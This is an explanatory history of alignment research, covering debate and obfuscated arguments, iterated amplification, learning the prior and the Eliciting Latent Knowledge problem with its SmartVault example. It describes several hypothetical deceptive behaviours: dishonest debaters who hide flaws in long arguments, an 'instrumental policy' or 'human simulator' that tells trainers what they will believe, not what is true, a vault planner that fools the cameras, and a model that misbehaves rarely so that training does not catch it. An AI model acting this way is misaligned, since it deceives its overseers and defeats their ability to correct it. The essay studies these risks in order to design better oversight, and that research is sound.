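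Debates could also fail to reach anything the judge could settle. At one stage, a random draw decided which debater chose the next topic, and a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question. The team responded by making debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the topic. Beth Barnes explained the idea in a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP. An honest debater who follows a lie down to an obvious error regains the lost points, whereas a liar who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points without finding an error.

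One of the last repairs dealt with an honest debater who knew that two claims, A and B, could not both be true but didn't know which was false. Giving each a probability of 50 per cent wrongly suggests a one-in-four chance that both are true. The new rule let the debater say that A was 50 per cent likely and that B was certainly false if A was true. This works when the doubt falls on two claims, but helps much less when it is spread over hundreds of claims, each almost certainly true.

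### The fault that remained

The team first came across this fault when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if nobody could show a flaw in it.

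A judge who preferred the perpetual motion argument for its simplicity would have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other. Barnes and colleagues doubted that judges could do this in subjects they didn't understand, and debate was supposed to make it unnecessary.

They also described the fault with a counting example. Suppose the debaters can count small ranges exactly but can only estimate large ones. If Alice gives a slightly wrong total, Bob can't tell which half of the range is wrong and has to guess. Each guess keeps about half of the errors in the range still being debated. If there were 8 errors at first, about one remains after three halvings, so a debate that needs twenty halvings will probably end on a count that Alice got right.

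In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano gave the problem a general form. An argument for a false conclusion is obfuscated if it meets these conditions:

1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
2. A small number of wrong steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
3. The argument is so long that no simple way of going through it is likely to turn up one of those steps.
4. Neither debater knows where the wrong steps are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

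An honest argument for a true conclusion can be as long as an obfuscated one and depend as heavily on every step. A dishonest opponent can then claim that it contains a mistake somewhere, without saying where. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater vouches for and the other doubts. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is nearly every step in the obfuscated one.

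The problem also depends on the honest debater being unable to persuade the judge that an opponent would have found any flaw that existed. If they could, the opponent's failure to locate a flaw would count in the honest debater's favour. Barnes and Christiano assume that they can't. The claim may be untrue, or the honest debater may not know whether it's true, or they may know it only from experience, as someone who has solved many physics problems can feel that one approach will be messier than another. A reader suggested in the comments that the debaters could argue about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but feared that a debater could not put such a feeling into steps a judge could check.

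She and Christiano looked for a way to recognise obfuscated arguments. People don't arrive at their beliefs through such arguments, but an honest expert often has to argue unnaturally too, replacing each intuition with steps that a layperson can follow. Both kinds of argument were also long and fragile. The honest arguments they wrote out for two of their physics questions each had about 30 claims before they were half finished. At the ends of the branches, where the judge would have to decide, the widest disagreement was between nearly 100 per cent and 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unrealistic.

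### The RSA-2048 illustration

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of about 617 digits that is the product of two secret primes. Internet security partly depends on numbers of this size being too hard to factor, but the illustration would work with any number that the debaters cannot factor.

Two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that there is no such factor below some number *X* and none above it, choosing *X* so that both claims look equally likely.

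The honest debater knows that at least one of the two claims is false but can't say which, because anyone who always knew which to object to could keep narrowing the range until they had factored the number. The dishonest debater likewise claims that one of the proof's steps must be wrong, without saying which. If the debate keeps splitting the range without anyone knowing where the factors are, it will almost certainly end in a range that contains none, where the dishonest debater's claim is true.

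Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments are visibly different kinds of argument. An honest debater might convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is far easier than factoring the number. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that there is none, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would be only weak evidence that none exists. Barnes also conceded to Filan that the proof would not be very long, and a judge could perhaps check all of it. Developers could ban this type of argument, since it is recognisable. The physics arguments worried Barnes and Christiano more because they looked much like honest ones. The two researchers also pointed out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

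### Checking steps at random

The difficulty of finding a flaw that neither debater can locate depends on how many flaws the argument has. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a debater who knew where the flaw was could narrow the argument down to it in ten halvings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If neither debater knows, the judge can only check steps at random, and ten checks have a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw. A 90 per cent chance would require checking 900 steps.

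Now suppose the argument is robust, so that the conclusion fails only if at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are flawed. If exactly 100 are flawed, a judge who checks ten steps at random has about a 65 per cent chance of finding a flaw (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Checking 22 steps raises that chance to just over 90 per cent.

Suppose a judge initially thinks an argument is equally likely to be sound or to have a single flaw. After checking ten steps and finding them all sound, the judge should still be only about 50.3 per cent confident that the whole argument is sound. If the alternative is an argument with 100 flaws, the same checks should raise the judge's confidence to about 74 per cent.

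Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion is right unless it has many flaws. Anyone who can check every step doesn't need an elaborate debate, because the two debaters can write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate a human can check them for mistakes.

### From PSPACE and NEXP down to MA

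The theoretical guarantee is therefore weaker. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA (Merlin-Arthur). MA is roughly NP with a checker who can make random choices. Merlin supplies a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, with a small chance of error.

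A reader's proposal in the comments helps to explain the drop. Each debater would first write down a detailed argument in language the judge understands, and the opponent could then quote from it. This would let the honest debater point to a contradiction or an unsupported statement. Barnes agreed that this would work and said it was close to how she imagined running debates in practice. But debaters with polynomial time can write only polynomially long arguments, so the method works only for questions that such an argument can settle. Debate was originally meant to verify arguments exponentially longer than anything the debaters could write down.

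The problem matters more because experts cannot always fit what they know into a short argument. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer even when they could not, in any reasonable time, write an argument that established the same confidence in steps a layperson could verify. Experts use concepts that shorten the argument, and they trust those concepts partly because they have seen them work. Similarly, an AI's concepts might let it answer a question quickly without helping it find the flaw in an argument built from different concepts.

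On this account, debate may still let people check arguments too long to follow unaided, provided the arguments are small compared with the computation used in training. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions would need larger or more fragile arguments than that.

### What the restatement added

Barnes and Christiano claimed little credit for the theory, since Geoffrey Irving and others had warned years earlier that the best play in a debate might be computationally intractable. They presented as new only their observation that, when people debate in ordinary language, a dishonest debater can often create this problem in a way that is hard to tell from honest play. If they are right, the weakness extends beyond special cases such as factoring.

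The team had only limited evidence for this. As far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect and had mostly judged the examples by eye. She thought she might notice a suspiciously roundabout argument about mechanics, but she would have no idea what a reasonable argument about quantum physics looked like. People judging an AI that knows far more than they do would be in that position much of the time.

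The statement is useful even to people who doubt the examples or dislike the rules of debate, because Barnes and Christiano measured debate against a goal that applies to any method of supervision. If a model can efficiently find the correct answer to a question, the method should favour that answer, using a manageable number of human judgements and a reasonable amount of computation. Obfuscated arguments can be used to test whether a proposed method meets this goal.

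The same problem can arise in iterated amplification, where a human breaks a question into smaller ones for the AI to answer, and those may be broken down again. Barnes explained in a comment that the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a breakdown that includes questions the AI doesn't know how to answer. People can't always distinguish this from a good breakdown without going through the whole tree of questions. Irving and colleagues had already given a reason to expect the two schemes to share weaknesses. PSPACE can be defined equivalently by games of polynomial length, which resemble debate, or by recursion to polynomial depth, which resembles amplification. Barnes only briefly sketched the extension to amplification, with a fuller post to follow.

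By 2021 she thought better rules could fix evasion and ambiguity, but that obfuscated arguments needed a different approach. Other researchers later designed new debate rules to deal with obfuscated arguments. She and Christiano turned instead to learning the prior, hoping to find a way to trust what a model has learned from data without making it argue for every conclusion step by step.

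## From iterated amplification to imitative generalization, 2016–2021

Christiano designed a scheme called learning the prior to fix a weakness in an older one, iterated amplification, which he was already working on in 2016. Other researchers noticed the weakness early, but Christiano took several years to state it precisely. Learning the prior, which he and Barnes later called imitative generalization, had its own weakness, and ELK grew out of that weakness.

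### The amplification loop

Even when a question is too hard for people, they may be able to say which smaller questions would settle it. Iterated amplification uses this ability to train an AI in rounds:

1. A person receives a question that is too hard for them and breaks it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current AI answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
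4. The trainers collect many of these assisted answers and train the AI to produce them directly, without the person.
5. The improved AI takes over in step 2, and the next round uses harder questions.

To see how the AI's ability grows, imagine a huge card index in which every card names another card. The question is which card someone reaches after following 64 links. At first the AI can follow only one link, but a person can use it to follow two by asking where the first link leads, then asking again from there. Once the AI has learned to answer two-link questions directly, the person can combine two of those to cover four links. Six doublings reach 64 links, and the person never has to ask more than two questions at a time.

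The argument for safety is that if the AI answers honestly in one round, a person who relies on it can honestly answer slightly harder questions, and an AI that imitates this person in the next round should also be honest. For the vault, the hope was that such an AI could tell the raters which consequences of a plan they had missed.

### Knowledge that does not break into pieces

The early objection concerned translation. Suppose the participants all speak English but no French. However finely they divide a French sentence into smaller questions, nobody answering those questions knows what the words mean. A neural network trained on enough text in both languages can still translate, because gradient descent has adjusted its weights slightly in response to each of a vast number of sentences.

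*My research methodology* develops this into a story about how every scheme that relies on AI assistants, including debate, could fail. In this story, gradient descent searches through possible models of physics until it finds one that predicts a large collection of videos. The model can also predict off-screen events, such as what code a computer is running. These predictions are worth money and have no close substitute.

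To get the same knowledge through amplification, assistants would have to do the search in pieces, and Christiano saw only two ways to divide the work. They could redo the search whenever a question came up, but it is far more complex than anything the AI can do while answering. Or they could remember the intermediate results from training, but those are too numerous and complicated to fit in the AI's weights.

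Developers who refuse to use the physical model will lose out to others who use it. But using it brings back the problem of the corrupted cameras, because a computer outside the developers' view may be carrying out part of a plan to deceive them, and amplification doesn't give them access to what the model predicts about that computer.

Christiano and colleagues later illustrated the gap with AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. They compared a more powerful future version with a model that could also break down and explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might cost much more to train, and would then fail the requirement that a scheme be competitive. They presented this as plausible but left open whether someone could refute it by showing that groups of people with AI help can learn anything gradient descent can.

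### Accessible and inaccessible information

In June 2020 Christiano called the missing knowledge "inaccessible information". He described a model that predicts what a woman, Alice, will say next. Trainers can compare its predictions with what she says. The model may also represent her thoughts in detail, because that helps it predict her words, but the trainers cannot check statements about what she is thinking.

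Under Christiano's definition, information can become accessible in two ways. Trainers may be able to check it directly, using other information that is already accessible. They may also get it by transfer, when the simplest model that gives them something they can check also happens to give them information they can't. For instance, if the simplest way to predict tomorrow is to simulate physics, trainers could keep the simulation running and read off what happens next year. Christiano didn't know how often transfer would work, even in cases like this. Information is inaccessible if people can't reach it through any number of uses of these two methods.

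Transfer looks unlikely for Alice's thoughts. A model of her speech may include a nearly complete model of her mind, but it would still need extra machinery to describe her thoughts in words. Christiano listed many similar pairs. People can check what their bank statement shows more easily than how much money they really have, and what appears on a computer screen more easily than whether someone has hacked the computer.

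He thought that inaccessible information would become a safety problem if people care about the inaccessible facts, the facts give a competitive advantage, and some AIs can use them to pursue a long-term goal. To show how large this advantage could be, he imagined a company that made every decision by testing its effect on easily measured numbers. The company would use up everything it didn't measure, including its code quality and its customers' goodwill. People who could use only accessible information might do as badly against AIs that could also use inaccessible information.

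The third condition is easier to meet than it may seem. An AI becomes dangerous if any accessible long-term goal gives it a reason to gather influence, whereas people can do well only if one particular thing is accessible, namely whether a plan leaves them in a good position.

### The instrumental policy

The obvious remedy is to train the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts anyway. Trainers can reward correct answers to the questions they can check, and plausible, mutually consistent answers to the rest. They express this as a loss *L*(*x*, *y*), a number that measures how bad answer *y* is to question *x*.

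The trainers want a model that works out what Alice is thinking and reports it. But a model that, given *x*, outputs whichever *y* will make *L*(*x*, *y*) lowest would do just as well in training. Christiano called this behaviour the instrumental policy. In effect, the model answers every question by working out which answer will most please the person training it.

On questions the trainers can check, the most pleasing answer is the true one, so the honest model and the instrumental policy agree. On other questions, the instrumental policy gives the answer that looks best to the trainers. If the truth sometimes looks slightly wrong to them, the instrumental policy scores better than the honest model. Otherwise the two score the same, and which one training produces depends on something other than the loss.

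Christiano feared that simplicity would favour the instrumental policy. The honest model needs machinery for translating its representation of Alice's mind into words, while the instrumental policy needs only a short instruction to predict the trainer's reaction. A model that understands a lot about the world can already make that prediction, though a weak model might not understand its trainers well enough to please them. The human simulator in the ELK report is closely related to this policy.

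An honest policy may take less computing time than the instrumental policy, which first works out what is true and then what to say. Christiano could not see how to use this. A training process that always preferred the fastest model would give up some of the ability that comes from preferring simple ones, and the result might not be competitive.

Paul Christiano concluded that amplification and debate probably could not be complete solutions. He still thought amplification was by far the best concrete scheme to start scaling up, and he knew of no other approach that made any progress on inaccessible information.

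### An argument for giving up search

Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) restated the problem with an example from astronomy. In a hypothetical world that has machine learning but has never discovered Newton's laws, people successfully train a network to predict where the planets will appear in the sky. They then want it to explain why the planets move as they do. They can reward accurate predictions, and they can reward explanations that are short and sound plausible, but they can't compare an explanation with laws that nobody knows. They would therefore be training the network to produce plausible explanations, which may be far from the truth.

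Flint read this as a strong argument against building AI by search. In machine learning, engineers set up a large space of possible programs and a procedure for scoring them, then search for a program that scores well. Flint compared this to a chopstick factory where one department makes sticks in all shapes and sizes and another only grades them. The method is useful when a good solution is easier to recognise than to design, as in telling pictures of cats from those of dogs. It fails when the graders can't tell an honest model from one that merely sounds right. Flint thought researchers should put more effort into designing AI from first principles, as engineers do with aeroplanes and microwaves.

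Christiano replied in the comments that search was far outperforming design in AI, and that there was no history of competitive designs to learn from. He had some hope that AI systems would eventually do the designing. If search came to look hopeless, he would switch to working on design, but for the time being he saw his job as preparing for a world that relied on search.

Another commenter pointed out that design only delays the difficulty. Even if engineers understand every part of an AI when they switch it on, what it then learns from reading a book is the product of a search that nobody designed. Flint agreed that the AI would keep searching after it was switched on, but wanted at least its basic architecture to be designed.

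Another comment objected to the example because ancient astronomers predicted the positions of heavenly bodies without Newton's laws, so a network that predicts planets well need not have discovered gravity. This is a reasonable doubt about any plan to extract knowledge from a predictor, since good predictions do not show which theory, if any, produced them. It applies less to the vault, whose predictor has to take the tampering into account.

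### Learning the prior

A month after describing inaccessible information, Christiano (2020) proposed a way to reach some of it, in *Learning the prior*. Suppose a developer has a large set *D* of past questions with known answers and wants answers to a new set *D*′ that may be quite different. The usual method is to fit a neural network to *D* and run it on *D*′. Many networks would fit *D* about equally well, and which one the developer gets depends on technical factors, such as how easily gradient descent finds it. These factors act as a prior, a set of beliefs held before seeing any data, and they have little to do with what a sensible person would believe.

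If *D* were small, the developer could hire somebody to study it and answer the new questions. If *D* were small but *D*′ were large, this person could answer a random sample of *D*′, and a network could learn to imitate them on the rest. The problem is hard when *D* has billions of examples, too many for anyone to study.

Christiano's idea was to have a machine look for the notes that such a person would have found most useful. Call a candidate set of notes *z*. Nobody has to read *D* to judge it. People only need to say how plausible *z* is, and how likely a particular answer *y* would be for a particular question *x* if *z* were true. The machine then looks for the *z* that makes this total as large as possible:

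log Prior(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The first term is the logarithm of the probability that people assign to *z* before seeing the data. The sum adds, for every question and answer in *D*, the logarithm of the probability that people would assign to the recorded answer if they took *z* as true. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the logarithms are zero or negative, and the best total is the one closest to zero.

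*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) derives the formula from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs from evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of *z* by the probability of the data given *z*, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the examples are independent, the winning *z* is the one a person would consider most probable after studying all of *D*. Christiano said he wanted *z* to represent a range of hypotheses with their probabilities, not just a single best guess. *Notes on Learning the Prior* expresses doubt that anything beyond the single best guess would follow from what he and others had written.

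### Huskies on snow

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* illustrates the scheme with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but can't name the breeds. They have a labelled set, *D*, in which every husky is on snow, and want labels for a second set, *D*′, in which some huskies are on grass.

A network trained on *D* in the usual way may learn that a picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. This rule correctly labels every husky in *D*, and so does the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. People can't choose between the rules using *D* alone, but they can reject the first because they find it implausible that a dog's breed would depend on the ground it stands on.

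With imitative generalization, *z* is a set of written instructions for labelling the pictures, and Barnes describes how to find and use it:

1. People judge how plausible various instructions are, and one model learns to imitate these judgements.
2. People judge how well various labels fit various pictures if the instructions are right, and a second model learns to imitate those judgements.
3. A search uses the two models to look for the instructions with the highest total. As it reaches new kinds of instructions, people judge some of them and the trainers update the models.
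4. People use the winning instructions to label a sample of *D*′, and a third model learns to label the rest as they would.

Most people cannot put a number on how plausible a page of instructions is, so Barnes suggests asking them to compare two versions and training the models on the comparisons.

Suppose both rules fit the photographs equally well and score −50 for the data. People find the wolf-like description fairly natural, so it gets −20 for its prior, and they find the snow rule strange, so it gets −35. The totals are −70 and −85, so the wolf-like description wins. A labeller who reads that description then labels a husky on grass correctly.

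The scheme's safety depends on the networks only having to imitate people on new examples of a kind they have already trained on. People generalize from snow to grass, so the result doesn't depend on how a neural network happens to generalize.

In the comments on *Learning the prior*, Charlie Steiner asked what would stop the imitating model from itself storing facts about the world, so that *z* no longer had to contain them. Christiano answered that the trainers reward this model only for predicting what a person would say after reading *z*, so they would not reward it for a correct answer where the person would give a wrong one.

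Daniel Kokotajlo raised a more serious objection. Suppose that a model trains on *N* human answers and then answers 10*N* more questions from the same pool. It can't tell training from use, but it could give a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10*N*). Such a model has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer, and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that the scheme guarantees only good average behaviour, and that rare failures need a separate remedy. But he replied that without something like learning the prior, overseers wouldn't know enough to tell which answers were bad.

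### What the notes could look like

Barnes presented imitative generalization as a research proposal rather than an algorithm because too much of it was still undecided. The main difficulty is that *z* has to hold everything a neural network could learn from the data, in a form that people can understand and a machine can search.

Ordinary text is easy to read but hard to optimize, because gradient descent can't adjust a sentence by a small amount. Barnes suggests that people could propose hypotheses and a model could learn to imitate their proposals. The text might be far too long for anyone to read, in which case amplification or debate could help people find the parts they need. But some knowledge may be impossible to put into words at a reasonable length. People learn to recognise a breed much faster from examples than from a description, and it's unclear what written instructions for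 folding a protein would look like.

The alternative is to make *z* a neural network with notes attached, for example that one neuron responds to dog ears and another indicates a husky. Barnes explains the advantage with the case of a blind labeller, who with text alone would have to go through a picture pixel by pixel and calculate where the edges are. If the labeller had an annotated network, they could run it and read off that it had detected fluffy fur and pointed ears.

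The notes could be wrong, though. A search that labelled the snow detector as a husky detector would fit the training pictures just as well. People would have to notice from the network's structure that this "husky detector" did not depend on ears, tail or coat, and give the note a low prior. This works only if they understand the network well enough to see which parts feed into which.

Christiano became less hopeful about a readable *z*. He had first imagined something much larger than a neural network, perhaps a library of books, which people would consult through another model. When a reader later asked about this, he said he had moved away from the idea, partly because of obfuscated arguments. To be competitive, *z* would probably have to look a lot like the weights of the network developers would otherwise have trained. He also wondered whether the scheme in some sense just restated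 the original problem.

According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, by 2022 Geoffrey Irving also thought *z* would likely end up being the weights. Barnes had said on Filan's podcast in 2021 that she knew of no version that seemed likely to work, although impractical versions would do roughly the right thing. If *z* is a network that people have learned to read, imitative generalization is close to microscope AI, a proposal in which people train a network, study what it has learned and use the knowledge themselves without deploying the network. Barnes had also noticed this resemblance. But imitative generalization searches for something readable from the start, whereas microscope AI tries to interpret a network after training.

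### Why the search drops the useful notes

All these difficulties might have practical answers, but the failure story in *My research methodology* applies even if the search works and people can read the result.

In the camera example, people hope to find a *z* that lets them predict the footage and tell whether somebody has tampered with a camera. But the best predictions might come from an extremely detailed model of the world in terms of atoms. The recorded video is itself a pattern of atoms in a computer's memory, and is easy to read out of the simulation. Someone with this *z* could predict the footage by following the rules for atoms and then reading the simulated memory, without needing to know which atoms make up the diamond.

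To answer questions about the diamond, they would need further notes that connect arrangements of atoms to everyday things. These are the notes the overseers want, but they don't improve the predictions, which were already as good as they could be. The notes also lower the prior, because a text with additional claims can't be more probable than the same text without them.

The following log-probabilities are invented:

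| Candidate *z* | Log prior | Log-likelihood of the footage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday account of diamonds, thieves and cameras | −300 | −9,000 | −9,300 |
| Model of atoms, with notes on which atoms make up everyday things | −1,200 | −5,000 | −6,200 |
| Model of atoms alone | −1,000 | −5,000 | −6,000 |

The everyday account is the easiest to believe, but it predicts the footage badly. The atomic model predicts the footage so much better that it makes up for its lower prior many times over. Adding the notes lowers the score by 200 without improving the predictions, so the search leaves them out. It would leave them out even if people were 90 per cent sure that the notes were right, because including them would still lower the score by about 0.1.

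The husky example worked because the useful description also helped to predict the labels, and people only had to choose between two rules that predicted equally well. Here the search can leave out the useful description. Developers could add questions about the diamond to the data, so that notes about it would help to predict the answers. But they have reliable answers only for cases that people already understand, and notes describing what a person would believe about the diamond would fit those answers just as well.

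Christiano then checked his story and found that it didn't make sense. The simulation has to include the computer running it, since the video is stored in that computer's memory, and no computer can simulate itself and its surroundings atom by atom. He described this as a chance to "breathe a temporary sigh of relief."

Christiano's repaired version no longer has the AI reason about atoms, since any real AI has to think about parts of the world in a rough, high-level way. Its concepts could still be more detailed than people's or, more realistically, simpler but alien to them. The AI could then predict the footage without using anything that people would recognise as a diamond, and notes linking its concepts to theirs would again take extra resources without any benefit. Christiano thought this could probably happen, although he called the story more exotic than his earlier ones and accepted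 that it defeated only the most obvious versions of the scheme.

The repair makes the story more believable but less exact. With atoms, it's clear what the missing notes would contain, but nobody can say much about what an alien concept contains. Christiano and colleagues call the general difficulty an ontology mismatch. In their version, the best way of predicting may use none of the familiar concepts, or it may keep the words but change what they refer to, which could be worse if nobody notices.

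### Why an early objection took years to act on

When *My research methodology* appeared in March 2021, Rohin Shah supported its general approach but asked Christiano how he decided that a failure story was convincing enough to start looking for a new algorithm. Shah remembered people raising translation and brilliant flashes of insight as hard cases for amplification as early as about 2016. As far as he could tell, the argument about inaccessible information was mostly a clearer and more general statement of the same objection, so he asked what had changed.

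Christiano replied that he had almost always been able to tell a story about how amplification might fail. The closest he came to not having one was while writing an early post about it, and he had one by the time he finished. He didn't see a sharp line between making big changes to an algorithm and adopting a new one. He thought the better question was why he had been so optimistic. Until the middle of 2017, he had considered it plausible that something like amplification would work without too many big changes.

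He remembered discussing translation at a workshop, probably in 2016. At the time he thought the learning could happen inside amplification's tree of questions. Assistants could each study part of the data and pass summaries upwards, and the main open problem would be keeping them aligned as they learned. Around then he also began to think that amplification might at best supply a wiser prior, which some other process would update on the evidence.

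Even in 2021 he did not think it obvious that learning inside the tree was impossible, and he knew of no clean written argument against it. The main problem was that the summaries were too large to memorise and took too much computation to work out again for each question. Obfuscated arguments also made him doubtful, because they suggested that very large trees might not work even if a model could memorise them. He said that this too should have been obvious in advance, but so many things might have been broken that he hadn't given each enough attention.

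Christiano moved towards applied research in 2016, which he said was a large part of the reason his views stopped changing so fast. Some people he knew thought it was unreasonable both to make that move with so much theory unsettled and to go back to theory in 2021. He still thought about theory part of the time after 2016, and by early 2018 he believed that amplification needed more fundamental additions. He discussed them with colleagues at OpenAI, mostly Irving, who he thought had never been as worried as he was. He thought this was partly because he applied a worst-case standard, while Irving wanted something good enough in practice.

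He had also been unsure what a safe system would need. He had a vague idea that overseers should be well informed about what an AI was doing, but he hadn't worked out which parts of this were hard or necessary. His thinking became clearer as he worked through many examples, including one in which somebody extorts an AI without making an explicit threat. This led him to write about whether overseers could learn everything an AI knows, and whether people could copy any strategy a hostile AI might use to gain influence.

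He wrote the 2020 posts largely to catch up on publishing ideas he already had. He thought imitative generalization was a significant improvement on the algorithm he had been considering for this problem, but not the final one. He expected to replace it sooner than he had replaced amplification because he was now working on theory full time.

Wei Dai, another commenter, was puzzled that in June 2020 Christiano had denied becoming more pessimistic about amplification, then proposed a different scheme only a month later. Christiano answered that the June essay dealt with the same kinds of hard cases as something he had written a year and a half earlier, and that he had wanted to explain them better.

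This history suggests that a counterexample alone was not enough to prompt a replacement. Translation showed that amplification would miss some knowledge, but not whether a cleverer tree could recover it. Christiano began designing a replacement after he had worked out what the missing knowledge had in common and why dividing up the learning probably would not help. This account is his own recollection from several years later, and he attributes the delay to his change of job as well as to the arguments.

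### How ontology identification came out of this work

Christiano and colleagues saw some hope of resolving the ontology mismatch. They asked readers to imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code, along with a program that turns it into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code themselves. But with the code, they could watch the simulation run and look for the parts that correspond to people and objects, and they might find the right correspondence within a few years.

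They wanted a description of how people could recognise the right correspondence for any given model, even if the procedure was too slow to use. It wasn't enough to hope that people would recognise it when they saw it. Without such a description, people would have a model that predicts extremely well but no way to ask it about the diamond, which was the problem imitative generalization was supposed to solve.

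"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also describes how Christiano arrived at this problem. He began with the more alarming possibility that gradient descent would produce a capable agent with goals of its own. Imitative generalization offered a way to learn what such an agent knows without creating the agent. The most obvious central difficulty was then ontology identification. The agent might care about something that is simple in its own model, such as its future observations. People who had the same model but couldn't connect it to their own concepts would be unable to use it well or tell whether the agent's plans were dangerous.

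A trained model might also contain learning processes of its own, which would have to be handled separately. Christiano and colleagues could not say whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining problem in ELK.

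## Eliciting latent knowledge as a problem statement, December 2021

By late 2021 Christiano was working with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group. The two of them and Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote up the difficulty that had made imitative generalization fail so that other people could work on it. In their announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, they described their main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem is hard.

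### A second output for the vault's predictor

Christiano and colleagues call the AI-run vault from the camera scheme the SmartVault. They picture its predictor working in two stages, first inferring what is happening and then turning that into a video. They add a second output, the reporter, which uses the same first stage to answer, in words, questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use only cases where people are sure of the answer. In these cases, a weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does, and any tampering it attempts is crude. A reporter trained this way might also answer honestly when a stronger AI does things nobody can follow. This seems reasonable because the predictor already contains the information about what happened, and the reporter only has to put it into words.

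To look for a way this could fail, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with an arrow from one node to another wherever the second depends on the first. Each node has a probability for each of its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Inference means setting the observed nodes to their observed values and calculating the probabilities of the rest.

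The two nets can be very different. A person's net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. An honest reporter could go through the points, find the diamond and check which of the person's descriptions fits that location.

Write *v*₁ for the footage so far, *a* for the actions, *v*₂ for the predicted footage and *z* for everything the predictor has inferred. Two reporters then matter:

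- Direct translator: answer = *Q*(*T*(*z*))
- Human simulator: answer = *Q*(*H*(*v*₁, *a*, *v*₂))

*T* translates the predictor's conclusions into values for the nodes of the human net. *H* works out the values a person would infer for those nodes from the actions and the footage. *Q* reads the answer from the nodes the question is about. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage, and ignores everything else the predictor has inferred.

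| What happens | What a person watching believes | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Label in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | It is there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No | No |
| The thief takes it after clumsily covering the lens | It is gone | No | No | No |
| The thief takes it after tampering that no human could detect | It is there | No | Yes | None, if the trainers are careful |
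| The thief takes it and the labellers miss an ordinary clue | It is there | No | Yes | Yes, by mistake |

If the training data contain only cases like the first three, the two reporters give identical answers and have the same loss, so the data don't determine which one gradient descent will find. If it finds the human simulator, the planner again has an incentive to choose plans that fool the cameras.

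The last row is worse, because the mistaken label makes the human simulator score better than the honest reporter. Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes the same problem for chatbots. A language model may answer that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, because such sentences usually end that way. Trainers can mark this answer wrong and sensible answers right. But if they mark even one false answer as right, the rule that fits all their examples is "say what the trainers believe" rather than "say what is true".

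Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside, although the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had focused on them in an earlier discussion of the same problem. They see several ways to reduce mistakes. If a reporter needs only 10,000 examples, for instance, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. Trainers could also penalise an answer only when somebody can produce one that is clearly better. Even perfect labels would not settle the choice between the two reporters, so they assume perfect labels and ask what else is needed.

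### Granting that the schemes work

One response is to find training cases in which the human simulator gives a wrong answer and the trainers know the right one. A trusted person could operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer checks for 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and believes the picture. A reporter that copies the observer gives a wrong answer and gets a lower score.

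A reporter could instead simulate a more thorough observer who checks for all 100. This reporter would get all these cases right, because the operator's plans use only ideas that humans can have. It would still miss an attack based on something no human knows, such as a fact about transistors that lets a harmless-looking series of actions corrupt a computer's memory.

Debate and amplification could teach people such facts. Christiano and colleagues doubt that anyone yet has a safe way to train the AI helpers, but they assume that the helpers work and honestly report what they find. With their help, an operator could carry out and label attacks that no unaided human would think of. The reporter can then simulate the best-informed human that the helpers could produce within the training budget. It fails only where the predictor has learned something that the helpers could not discover and explain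 within that budget. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes this as a gap between what gradient descent can learn and what human-comprehensible inquiry can learn with similar computing resources.

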